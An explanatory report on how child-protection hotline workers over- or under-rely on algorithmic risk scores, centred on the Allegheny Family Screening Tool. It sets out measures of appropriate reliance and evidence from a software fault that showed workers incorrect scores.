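# Over-reliance and under-reliance on algorithmic advice in screening decisions

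## What do screening workers decide, and what can go wrong when an algorithm advises them?

A screening decision determines which cases get a closer look. Child-protection hotlines, bail courts, radiology departments and recruiters all make such decisions, and the person deciding increasingly has an algorithm's score or recommendation to consider. That person can follow wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject correct advice (under-reliance).

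Much of the evidence from real rather than laboratory decisions comes from child-maltreatment hotlines in the United States, especially the one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh. In August 2016, that hotline began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). According to *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024), the AFST was the first automated risk model to advise decision-makers in child protection. Two of the three researchers helped build it.

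### From the call to the decision

In a typical call, a teacher might report that two siblings have come to school hungry and unwashed for weeks, and that their mother smelled of alcohol when she picked them up. The call becomes a referral, which is a report about one or more children, and workers decide on the referral as a whole.

Pennsylvania law first sorts referrals into two groups, and the hotline worker has no say in this. The county must start investigating allegations of abuse or severe neglect within 24 hours. It can choose whether to investigate the second group, "general protective services" referrals, which mostly allege neglect and include the teacher's call. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) reports that 11,751 of the 15,768 referrals to the hotline in 2017 were in this second group. The county then had 34 screeners and supervisors,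 and a typical referral took them 30 to 60 minutes.

The worker questions the teacher and then looks up the people involved. Allegheny County links records across its services, so the worker can see past child-welfare involvement, jail bookings, and use of mental-health, addiction and homeless services for the child, siblings, parents and any other adult in the house. Workers had this access before the tool existed, but the county had no way to make sure they used it consistently. Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) gives the example of a father's recent criminal record, which might sway the decision about one child and be ignored for another.

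Next the worker rates risk and safety, runs the AFST, and takes a recommendation to a supervisor, who makes the decision. If they want to know more before deciding, they can send someone to see the child (a "field screen"). The county requires a field screen for some referrals, such as when the allegations affect a child aged three or younger.

A worker who screens out the teacher's referral closes it without an investigation and may suggest services to the family. If the worker screens it in, an investigator visits the home. The investigator, who never sees the score, speaks to teachers and relatives, may gather medical information, and has 60 days to finish. The agency may then open a case, which can mean that a social worker monitors the family or that the family must accept services. In the most serious cases, a court orders the child's removal.

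Both choices are common. Between April 2010 and May 2016, workers screened out 52% of the referrals on which they had discretion. Either choice can do harm, since an investigation intrudes on a family that may not need it and screening out a referral may leave a child in danger. Workers have little chance to learn which of their decisions were mistakes because, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note, they do not hear what became of the families except in rare cases of death or near-death.

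### How the first version produced a score

The first AFST consisted of two regression models, which its developers built from referrals made between 2010 and 2014. They tried more than 800 variables from the county's records and kept 112. One model estimated the probability that a child would enter foster care within two years if the worker screened the referral in. The other estimated the probability that someone would refer the child again within two years if the worker screened the referral out.

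These are roundabout targets, and the developers explained why they settled for them. To learn a child's underlying risk, they would have needed a group of children whom the agency left alone after the first call, and no such group exists, because every past referral went through a decision that changed what happened next. Deaths and near-deaths would have been a more objective target but were far too rare. The developers found only 21 children who had suffered one more than 50 days after a referral, over a period of almost five years. (Workers had screened out ten of them.)

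The software then turned each probability into a score from 1 to 20 by rank, so that a 20 meant the top 5% of risk. With *P* for a child's removal score and *R* for the same child's re-referral score, the rule for what the worker saw was:

- shown score = the highest value of *P* or *R* for any child on the referral
- mandatory flag = yes, if any child's *P* is 18 or more

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that fits the two siblings the teacher reported. The older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scores 7 and 11. The worker sees a 15, but not which child or outcome it is for. No flag appears, because the flag depends on the highest removal score, which is 12. A referral could show a 20 without a flag if the 20 came from the re-referral model.

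The flag was labeled "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still screen the referral out. The county documented and reviewed each such override (any decision that goes against the algorithm's recommendation). In the developers' test on past referrals, 24% would have been flagged. About 22% of the flagged group entered foster care within two years, compared with about 2% of the group the tool rated low. So the flag picked out families at much higher risk, though most had no child removed in that time.

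Another measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen child who was later removed had a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. Random scores would give 50%. The county first published figures of 77 to 78% for the removal model, but corrected this to 70% after the developers realised that some children in the test data had siblings in the data used to build the model.

In early 2017, about one in ten referrals got no score because the county had no more than basic demographic data on anyone involved.

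### Later versions, and other places

Version 2 replaced the first version at the end of 2018 and dropped the re-referral model. Vaithianathan and colleagues gave several reasons. A high re-referral score could mean only that the parents were fighting over custody and kept calling the hotline. Hotline calls are also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model that predicts them reproduces that disproportion. Hotline staff found cases with high re-referral scores less convincing as cases to investigate, and a comparison with hospital records suggested that the re-referral model added no information about injuries beyond what the removal model captured.

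The county also turned the flag into a "high-risk protocol" for referrals with a score above 17 and a child aged 16 or younger. The software now sets these to "screen in" by default, and a supervisor who disagrees must justify the override in writing. A new "low-risk protocol" recommended screening out when the score was below 11 and every child was at least 12. Under both protocols, the worker sees the label instead of the score. The high-risk protocol covered 24% of referrals, although scores of 18 to 20 are defined to cover only 15% of individual children. Much of the gap presumably arises because each referral takes the score of its highest-scoring child.

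Version 3 came into use in July 2019 and was still the latest when Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote in April 2024. By then the low-risk protocol had grown to cover scores up to 12 where all children were seven or older, according to a research summary that Allegheny County published the same month. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as in use but gives no version number. The first version matters most for the evidence on wrong advice, because it was running when a software fault showed some workers incorrect scores. In this report, the shown score is what appeared on the screen, and the recomputed score is what the model produces from correct inputs, though that score can still be wrong about the child.

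Other agencies have followed Allegheny. *Recognize* (Brodsky, 2026), a report from an advocacy group that favours these tools, lists Northampton County in Pennsylvania, Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer counties in Colorado, Los Angeles County, and the state of Idaho. They do not all use the tools for the same decision. The Los Angeles model helps supervisors oversee investigations already under way, whereas StateScoop reported that Idaho planned to show risk scores to intake workers as well as supervisors.

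Some agencies elsewhere have abandoned such tools. Illinois dropped its tool, Ho and Burke reported for the Associated Press in *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (2022). Oregon halted one and California abandoned plans for another, both partly over racial equity. In 2023 the Justice Department was reportedly scrutinising Allegheny County, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026). Federal policy has since shifted toward promoting these tools. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which oversees child welfare federally, promoted risk models in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) and has awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to pilot them.

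### Following wrong advice, rejecting right advice

Suppose a mother has two entries in the county's database. The matching software does not catch every duplicate, so the AFST can miss records under the second entry, and in this case it shows a score of 4. The caller describes a small child left alone overnight, and the worker would find the second entry and its earlier referrals by searching. A worker who closes the referral because of the 4 is over-relying on the tool and making an error of omission, which means failing to act because the system raised no alarm.

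In the reverse case, an error of commission, a worker acts because the system wrongly raised an alarm. Suppose a father in a custody dispute calls for the sixth time with the same complaint, which earlier investigations found baseless. The first AFST might well have scored the referral 19. A worker who screens it in because of that score, despite the earlier findings on file, commits this error. The score may be a sound forecast, because the father will probably call again, but it is still bad advice about whether to investigate.

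Researchers call the tendency behind both mistakes automation bias, which means following automated advice despite available information that contradicts it. If the second database entry had been impossible to find and the caller had been vague, it would be unfair to blame automation bias for the worker following a wrong score, because the contradicting information would not have been available.

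Under-reliance means rejecting good advice. Suppose a grandmother calls with a vague worry, and the AFST raises the mandatory flag because of a long history scattered across several agencies' records. The worker, who has had no time to piece that history together, gets the supervisor's approval to close the referral. If the flag was right, this is under-reliance. One possible cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than people. The worker may remember a family that scored 20 last month and turned out to be fine. But under-reliance does not prove aversion, since the worker may just have been in a hurry.

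*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) traces the two ideas to different kinds of work. Research on automation bias developed around highly automated cockpits, where pilots tended to rely on the system's cues instead of checking the instruments themselves. Studies of medical diagnosis and industrial control rooms followed. In all these settings, there is a correct answer at the time of the decision, and an attentive person could in principle find it.

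Research on algorithm aversion grew out of forecasting experiments. In one, people predicted how students would do on an MBA programme from their admissions data. Participants sometimes preferred human judgment despite clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate, and they relied on the algorithm less after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. Such forecasts cannot always be right, so anyone who uses an algorithm to make them for long enough will see it make mistakes. Other experiments found that people would knowingly accept less accuracy in return for some control over the algorithm's output.

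Hotline workers could be prone to either aversion or over-reliance. They might distrust the score because it is a forecast. But they also have to check a live allegation against many records in little time, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance. The earlier research alone was not enough to predict which tendency would be stronger.

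### Why adherence is not trust

Many studies measure reliance by the adherence rate, the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation, and treat a high rate as a sign of trust. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this does not work at a hotline, because the score captures only one of the things the worker has to weigh.

The developers designed the AFST to estimate long-run risk, as a supplement to the worker's attention to the present crisis. Training sessions before the launch taught workers that the score did not reflect anything about the current allegation, that they could screen in a referral with a low score, and that a supervisor could screen out one with a high score. Version 2 made this separation less clear by adding the type of allegation to the model's inputs. The law also limits the decision, since a report's failure to meet the legal definition of maltreatment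 is a reason to screen it out, whatever the family's history. Resources limit it too. The hotline screened in around 45% of referrals both before and after the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think the likely reason is that the agency investigates as many as it has staff for.

A worker can believe a score of 19 and still close the referral because the caller's complaint is trivial and an investigator visited the family last month. Another worker can think the tool is worthless and still make decisions that match its scores all year, because the information in the calls happens to support the same decisions. Using the adherence rate to measure trust would misclassify the first worker as distrustful and the second as trusting. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found something like the first pattern in transcripts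 of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers were unlikely to change a decision to fit the score, yet showed no principled resistance to the tool.

Allegheny County hoped for what researchers call complementarity, in which a person with an algorithm decides better than either would alone, so it did not want full adherence either. The hope seems reasonable because the model can use hundreds of data fields that the worker has no time to read, while only the worker has heard the teacher. But complementarity requires workers to override the score in the right cases, and an adherence rate does not measure whether they do.

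## How can anyone tell whether an override was right?

Suppose an algorithm's advice is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and wrong in the other 200. Ruth overrides 5% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, making 40 mistaken overrides and 100 good ones. She follows the advice in the remaining 860 cases, an adherence rate of 86%. She also decides 860 cases correctly, 760 by following right advice and 100 by overriding wrong advice, but it is a coincidence that the two totals match.

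Tom also overrides 140 cases, but he picks them at random. He overrides correct advice about 112 times and wrong advice about 28 times, so he decides about 716 cases correctly. If he had never overridden the advice, he would have got 800 right.

Ruth and Tom both have an adherence rate of 86%, yet Ruth gets 60 more cases right than the algorithm and Tom gets 84 fewer. Other workers with the same rate could differ even more. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) worked out the possible range in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. With 86% adherence to advice that is 80% accurate, final accuracy can be anywhere from 66% (if every override is wrong) to 94% (if every override is right). In a more extreme example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people follow two-thirds of advice that is right two-thirds of the time, and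 their accuracy could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

### When overriding helps

Let *p* be the share of cases in which the advice is right, *a* the override rate on right advice, and *b* the override rate on wrong advice. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding wrong advice always produces the right answer, so:

- accuracy with overrides = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*
- accuracy without overrides = *p*
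- gain from overriding = (1 − *p*)*b* − *pa*

The gain is positive only if:

- *b*/*a* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

When advice is right 80% of the time, a worker's overrides help only if the worker overrides wrong advice at more than 4 times the rate of right advice. Ruth's ratio is 10, so her overrides help. Tom overrides wrong and right advice at the same rate, which does harm whenever the advice is right more than half the time.

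If the advice is right 95% of the time, the break-even ratio rises to 19, and Ruth no longer reaches it. In every 1,000 cases she would correct 25 of the algorithm's mistakes and add 47 or 48 of her own. She is as good at spotting wrong advice as before, but there is much less of it. So when an agency improves its model, overriding that used to help can start to do harm, even if the staff haven't changed.

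Schoeffer and colleagues state the same condition in terms of counts: good overrides must outnumber bad ones. This limits how often a worker can override the advice and still beat the algorithm. If the advice is right 80% of the time, a worker who follows less than 60% of it can't do so, because they override more than 40% of the advice and only 20% is wrong. If the advice is right 95% of the time, the minimum is 90%.

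We can check whether real people meet the condition by using percentages that Schoeffer and colleagues calculated for two earlier experiments. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021), the advice was right 67% of the time and one group of participants followed 86% of it. They overrode about 13% of the wrong advice and 15% of the right advice, which is slightly worse than overriding at random. In an experiment that Schoeffer ran with other colleagues, the advice was right only 57% of the time. Participants who saw no explanations overrode 50% of the wrong advice and 33% of the right advice. The ratio of those two rates was 1.5, above the break-even of 1.3, so they did slightly better than the algorithm even though they followed only 60% of its advice.

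A supervisor who reviews a handful of one worker's overrides could easily mistake luck for good judgment. Suppose the advice is right in seven of ten cases and the worker overrides three at random. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate an 18% chance that this worker gets more cases right than the algorithm. Larger samples don't always help. If the advice is right in 60 of 100 cases and the worker overrides five at random, the chance is still 31%.

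### When the two mistakes have different costs

So far, every mistake has counted the same. For a hotline, let *M* be the cost of the harm missed when a worker wrongly screens out a referral, and *N* the cost of a needless investigation. There are now two break-even conditions, since an override can go in either direction. Each uses the accuracy and override rates for that kind of advice alone:

- advice to screen out, overridden by screening in: *b*/*a* > [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (*N*/*M*)
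- advice to screen in, overridden by screening out: *b*/*a* > [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (*M*/*N*)

Suppose missed harm is ten times as bad as a needless investigation, and advice to screen in and advice to screen out are each right 80% of the time. The break-even ratio is then 40 for workers who want to screen out against the advice, but only 0.4 for workers who want to screen in against it. A break-even ratio below 1 means even random overrides would help. The agency should then recommend screening out less often, because one in five referrals it recommends screening out involves real harm.

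Weighting errors this way can reverse the verdict on Ruth, even though her accuracy stays at 86%. If her 100 good overrides all spared families an investigation and her 40 bad ones all missed harm, she prevented losses of 100*N* and caused losses of 400*N*. If instead the good overrides all caught harm and the bad ones all led to needless investigations, she prevented 1,000*N* and caused 40*N*.

In the developers' test of the AFST's mandatory flag, about 22% of flagged referrals led to foster care within two years. If an investigation counts as needed only when the child is later placed in foster care, the flag was wrong about 78% of the time. By that standard, workers should override every flag if a needless investigation is as bad as a missed case. Following the flag makes sense only if a missed case is at least 3.5 times as bad. Many people would accept that ratio, but it is a value judgment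 that accuracy figures can't settle.

### The published measures

The simplest of the many proposed measures of reliance are the agreement fraction, also called the adherence rate, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used both. For numerical estimates, researchers often use "weight of advice", which measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that these measures only describe how much people rely on advice. Measuring whether they rely on it appropriately is harder, because that means following good advice and rejecting bad advice.

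Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, treat appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong, case by case, and act on the difference. To measure it, they ask people for a first answer, show them the advice, and ask for a final answer. They leave out cases where the first answer already matched the advice. A worker who was going to screen in the referral anyway and then sees a high score hasn't relied on the score in any way that a researcher can observe. From the remaining cases they calculate two rates:

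- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right
- relative self-reliance (RSR) = refusals of wrong advice / cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues tested this on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was right exactly half the time. Without explanations, people switched to right advice 30% of the time (the RAIR) and to wrong advice 28% of the time (an RSR of 72%). They could barely tell the two apart and were simply reluctant to switch. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but neither rate can show this without the other. When the software highlighted the words behind its advice, people switched to right advice 39% of the time and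 to wrong advice 31% of the time, which suggests they had become a little better at telling the difference.

Requiring a first answer is a problem outside the laboratory. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real settings nobody decides independently before seeing the advice, and that people made to commit to a first answer may cling to it. Allegheny's workers rate risk and safety before they run the AFST, but make their recommendation only afterwards.

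Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to classifying reliance by counting mistakes. Tom's main problem, for example, is that he can't tell which advice is wrong. He follows wrong advice 172 times and rejects right advice 112 times, so a count of his mistakes suggests that he mainly over-relies on the advice, even though he would do better if he followed it every time.

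Guo and colleagues separate these two problems. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the advice, given that it differs from the person's own first opinion. They then compare four scores, which can be numbers of correct decisions or payoffs that reflect unequal costs:

- *R*₀, the baseline: the better of always following the advice and always following the person's first opinion
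- *R*, the benchmark: the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two as well as the available information allows
- *R*ᵐ: the ideal decision-maker's score if forced to follow the advice exactly as often as the real person does
- *B*: the real person's score

The loss then has two parts, each a fraction of the possible improvement over the baseline:

- reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / (*R* − *R*₀), from following the advice too often or too rarely
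- discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀), from following it in the wrong cases

Suppose Ruth and Tom's 1,000 cases are the ones in a larger caseload where their first opinion differed from the advice, and that the available information was enough to settle every case. The baseline is then 800 correct decisions and the benchmark is 1,000. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the advice 860 times would get 940 right. Ruth and Tom therefore each lose 60 of the 200 possible correct decisions above the baseline because they follow the advice slightly too often. Ruth loses another 80, and Tom another 224, because they override the advice in some of the wrong cases.

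| Measure | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 86% | 86% |
| Switch fraction | 86% | 86% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 72% |
| RAIR | 95% | 86% |
| RSR | 50% | 14% |
| Reliance loss | 30% | 30% |
| Discrimination loss | 40% | 112% |

The distinction mattered when Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this hardly worsened their results. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so getting people to trust the AI less overall would hardly have helped. Their main method exaggerates how much of the loss was avoidable, because it assumes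 an ideal decision-maker would always know whether to side with the person's answer or the AI's, but they reached the same conclusion with a more conservative method.

Schoeffer and colleagues instead offer a single number, *Q*, which places a person's accuracy on a scale from the worst possible at their adherence rate (0) to the best (1). Ruth scores 0.71 and Tom 0.20. The researchers recommend *Q* for comparing studies, but scores need to be read alongside the accuracy of the advice. When people follow advice more often than it is right, someone who overrides at random has a *Q* equal to the share of advice that is wrong. A score of 0.3 would therefore be better than random (0.2) with advice that is 80% accurate, but worse than random (0.4) with advice that is 60% accurate.

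Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it. Ten checked whether people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two asked whether the advice had changed decisions for better or worse. The choice affects the results. If a person's initial answer matches the AI's wrong answer and the person keeps it, the case counts as over-reliance under the first approach, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude it.

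Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. The measures also require knowing the right answer. Schemmer and colleagues knew which of their hotel reviews were fake, but hotline staff seldom know which screening decision was right.

### Why a hotline can't just check the answers

A county can check overrides that screen referrals in much better than overrides that screen them out. If a worker overrides a low score and screens the referral in, the county learns whether the child was later removed. But if a supervisor approves an override and closes a flagged referral, the county can't find out whether an investigation would have led to removal, because there was no investigation.

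Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone gets to see, which is known as the selective labels problem. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, explain that this problem affects the model as well as the evaluation. A model trained on investigated referrals estimates the chance of removal for the kinds of referrals that workers chose to investigate. Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving more weight to investigated referrals that resemble the uninvestigated ones. But if workers always screen out a certain kind of referral, there are no similar investigated referrals to use.

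De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling that gap with the workers' own judgment, by training the model to copy decisions on which workers consistently agree. They acknowledge that this assumes workers are correct when they consistently agree, which the data can't confirm. The method may improve a model, but it can't be used to judge overrides because it would count the workers' shared opinion as the right answer.

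Even when the county sees an outcome, the decision may have changed it. Suppose a worker overrides a low score, an investigator visits, and the family gets help with an addiction. Nobody calls the hotline about the family again. In the records, this looks the same as an investigation of a family that was never at risk, so an override that worked could count as a mistake.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) compares two models using more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline. One was built from all the calls and the other from only the calls that workers had screened out. Both predicted whether someone would refer the child again within six months. The model built from all calls looked better when the researchers compared the predictions with what had actually happened. But many families in those data had received an investigation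 that lowered their risk, so this model rated similar families as safe.

What a screener needs to know is what will happen if nobody investigates. To estimate this, Coston and colleagues averaged the following quantity over all calls:

- *s* + [(1 − *T*)/(1 − *π*)] × (*Y* − *s*)

Here *s* is the predicted chance of another referral if the worker screens the call out, *T* is 1 if the worker screened it in and 0 otherwise, *π* is the estimated chance that workers would screen in such a call, and *Y* is 1 if there was another referral. The second part of the formula is zero for a screened-in call, leaving only the prediction. For a screened-out call, it corrects the prediction by its observed error. If workers screen out only a quarter of a certain kind of call, each correction counts four times, to account for the similar calls they screened in. The method is called "doubly robust" because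 it works if either the prediction or the estimate of workers' behaviour is accurate.

By this standard, the ranking reversed and the model built from screened-out calls was better. The researchers also checked the models against removals, which neither had been trained to predict. If the hotline had screened in the half of calls that each model rated riskiest, the model built from all calls would have caught just over half of the children the agency later removed from their homes, compared with 73% for the other model.

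The method assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the worker's decision and the child's risk. Coston and colleagues think this assumption may be reasonable, because the data include the type of allegation and the worker's own ratings of risk and danger. The assumption is much less plausible for overrides, so the correction is least reliable for them. Workers often override a score because of something the caller said, which, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, the model cannot access.

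The model also predicts something different from what the worker has to decide. The AFST predicts removal from home, while the worker wants to know whether a child is at risk and whether someone should visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that an agency can often make a child safer with services that keep the family together. A worker who overrides a low score and gets such a family help has done the job well, but the override looks wrong if it is judged by whether the child was removed. The researchers found that Allegheny's workers did treat as high-risk some cases that a model of removal would not flag. They also warn that if workers screened for removal alone, families would have reason to see every investigator as someone who had come to take their children.

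Changing the target doesn't remove the difficulty. Coston and colleagues used re-referral because the county can observe it whether or not it investigates. But Allegheny dropped re-referral as a target for the AFST, partly because custody disputes produce repeated calls.

### What better study designs can recover

An agency can avoid some of these problems by calculating a score for every referral and choosing at random which scores to show screeners. Researchers then compare the two groups of referrals on an outcome they can observe for all the children, such as hospital treatment for injuries. Because the choice was random, any difference beyond random variation is the effect of showing the score.

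This design also works without a first answer from the worker. Suppose workers screen in 70% of the referrals that score 19 or 20 when they can see the score, and 62% when they can't. Seeing the score then changed the decision in at least 8 of every 100 such referrals, while most of the other agreement would have happened anyway. But the experiment can't show which overrides were right, and an average effect of zero could be the result of many good and bad overrides cancelling out. Because it compares workers with and without a score, it also can't show how the algorithm would do alone. If workers apply what they learn from the scores they see to other referrals, the experiment will understate the tool's effect.

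If calls go to whichever worker is free, strict and lenient workers get similar families, so researchers can compare their outcomes without running an experiment. Suppose strict workers screen in 55% of referrals and lenient workers 45%, and later injuries affect 2.5% of the strict workers' children and 3% of the lenient workers' children. The extra 10 investigations per 100 referrals prevented half an injury, or one injury for every 20 extra investigations. This estimate applies to borderline families, whose treatment depends on who answers the phone. Overrides are often close calls for these families, but the estimate can't be applied to families that every worker would screen in.

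Comparing strict and lenient workers requires that calls be assigned to them almost at random. De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that staff on night or weekend shifts may get very different calls, so researchers should compare workers on the same shift. The strict workers must also screen in everyone the lenient ones would, and must affect families only through the screening decision. The software fault at the Allegheny hotline created a different kind of accidental experiment, because it changed the score that workers saw without changing the family.

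Researchers can also use differences between decision-makers to compare people with the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) and Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) developed this approach, with bail decisions as a main application. At a hotline, it would start with the worker who screens in the most referrals, because that worker's cases have the most known outcomes. Suppose this worker screens in 60 of every 100 referrals and a stricter colleague with a similar caseload screens in 45. Researchers drop the 15 of the first worker's 60 with the lowest algorithm scores, then check whether the agency later removed more children in the remaining 45 referrals than in the colleague's 45. If so, the algorithm did better than the colleague at choosing which additional referrals to close. This comparison doesn't require guessing what would have happened to families that were never investigated.

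But the comparison still treats removal as the measure of success. A colleague who screened in families because they needed services would score worse than the algorithm, even if those choices were better for the children.

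## Did hotline workers notice when the score was wrong?

The software fault at the Allegheny hotline lasted until 1 February 2019, two and a half years after the AFST's launch. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that workers did not know about it. When the fault made scores too low, workers still screened in those referrals at least as often as similar ones with correct scores. It is less clear whether they noticed anything wrong with the scores.

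### The fault

Each time a worker ran the tool, the software searched the county's databases for the history of everyone on the referral. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that some of these live searches returned zeros even when records existed. A mother with three earlier referrals might be counted as having none, and the model would use that wrong count to score the family.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes a programming mistake that would produce such zeros, though it does not connect the mistake to them. Programmers had set some variables to draw on the tables that hold a referral's data after processing. During a call, the data are still in temporary tables, so a search of the final tables can return no data.

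A false zero lowered the score if the missing record counted as a sign of risk, but could raise it if the record counted in the family's favour, as receiving public benefits did for 45% of families.

The county later recomputed the scores from corrected data, so researchers could compare the new scores with the ones workers had seen. They used referrals from August 2016 to December 2017, but excluded those without a score and those where workers had no discretion because the law required an investigation or one was already under way. This left 11,802 referrals in the 2020 paper, covering 27,575 child records.

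A 2022 reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues covers 10,946 referrals from the same months. The displayed score was too low for 53% of them, too high for 24% and exactly right for 22%. Most errors were small. Even among referrals that merited a mandatory flag, only 10% had a score off by more than five points.

The fault did more damage to the flags, because a flag disappears if the removal score drops by just one point, from 18 to 17. In the table below, a referral should have been flagged if its recomputed removal score was 18 or more.

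| | Flag on screen | No flag on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Merited a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Did not merit a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

Workers therefore saw a flag on only 31% of the referrals that should have had one. In 223 of the referrals with a missing flag, the score shown was still correct, which could happen when it came from the re-referral model, because that model did not affect the flag. Wrong flags were rare, so the fault provides plenty of evidence about errors of omission but very little about errors of commission.

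### What workers did with the wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues first checked whether the tool had changed decisions, since wrong scores can't mislead workers who ignore every score. Before the launch, workers screened in 58% of the referrals that merited a flag, compared with 71% afterwards. The overall screen-in rate stayed at around 45%, so the hotline was investigating different families rather than more of them.

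The researchers then looked at referrals with wrong scores. When the score shown was 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of the referrals whose scores were too low and around 30% of the others. Among referrals that merited a flag, workers screened in about the same share whatever score appeared, even when the removal score shown was more than 12 points too low.

The pattern was weaker for scores that were too high. Workers screened in 66% of all flagged referrals but 57% of the wrongly flagged ones. Below the highest band of scores, workers screened in referrals with inflated scores about as often as referrals that had correctly received the same score.

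Investigators' later decisions suggest that the hotline workers had chosen sensibly. Among investigated referrals in the 11-to-15 band, the agency accepted for services more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators never saw the scores, so they could not have based their decisions on them.

The flag itself can't explain most of the rise from 58% to 71%. By the 2022 counts, 69% of the referrals that merited a flag did not show one, and workers screened these in as often as those that did. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most of the referrals missing a flag still showed high scores, and suggest that the tool may have made workers pay more attention to family history.

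The screeners' job also changed when the county introduced the tool. *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (Hornby Zeller Associates, 2018) describes how screeners had previously gathered information for supervisors, who made the decision. From August 2016, screeners also rated risk and safety and made a recommendation. The researchers compared 2015 with early 2016 and found no trend already under way, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the new duties.

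### The 2022 regression

The reanalysis uses logistic regression, which estimates how each factor multiplies the odds of a decision while holding the other factors fixed. A coefficient of 0 means no difference. A coefficient of 0.53 multiplies the odds by 1.7, so workers who would otherwise screen in 50% of referrals would screen in 63%. De-Arteaga and colleagues included 12,680 referrals from before the launch and 10,946 from after it, and adjusted for the month, the worker and the types of allegation.

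The researchers ran the regression once for workers' decisions and once for the results of investigations. A result counted as positive if the agency accepted the family for services or reopened a closed case. Coefficients marked † met the researchers' 1% threshold for statistical significance.

| Factor | Worker screens in | Services or reopened case |
|---|---|---|
| Each point of recomputed score | 0.064† | 0.082† |
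| After the launch | −0.620† | −2.094† |
| Each point of recomputed score, extra effect after the launch | −0.002 | 0.087† |
| Merits a flag | −0.216† | 0.054 |
| Merits a flag, extra effect after the launch | 1.170† | 0.326 |
| Shown score too high | 0.174† | 0.203 |
| Shown score too low | 0.530† | 1.015† |
| Wrong flag | 0.721 | −1.445 |
| Missing flag | −0.220† | 0.125 |

Even before the launch, when nobody could see a score, workers were more likely to screen in referrals with higher recomputed scores (0.064). They were slightly less likely to screen in referrals that would have merited a flag than expected from those scores alone (−0.216). After the launch, each point of score counted for about as much as before (−0.002), but the odds of screening in fell by almost half for referrals that did not merit a flag (−0.620) and rose by about 70% for those that did (−0.620 + 1.170 = 0.550).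 Investigation results also followed the recomputed score more closely than before (0.087).

Among referrals with the same recomputed score, workers were more likely to screen in those for which the fault had made the displayed score too low (coefficient 0.530). If they had simply followed the displayed score, they would have been less likely to do so. Investigations of these referrals also more often led to services or a reopened case (coefficient 1.015), which supports the workers' choices.

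A missing flag slightly lowered the odds that workers screened in a referral (−0.220). But 86% of the referrals with a missing flag also had a score that was too low, and for these the coefficients for the two errors add up to 0.310. Workers were therefore still more likely to screen them in than comparable referrals with correct scores. The researchers consider this strong evidence that workers avoided errors of omission.

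Scores that were too high made workers slightly more likely to screen in a call (0.174). The resulting investigations were no less likely than others to lead to services or a reopened case (0.203), so the extra investigations may have been justified.

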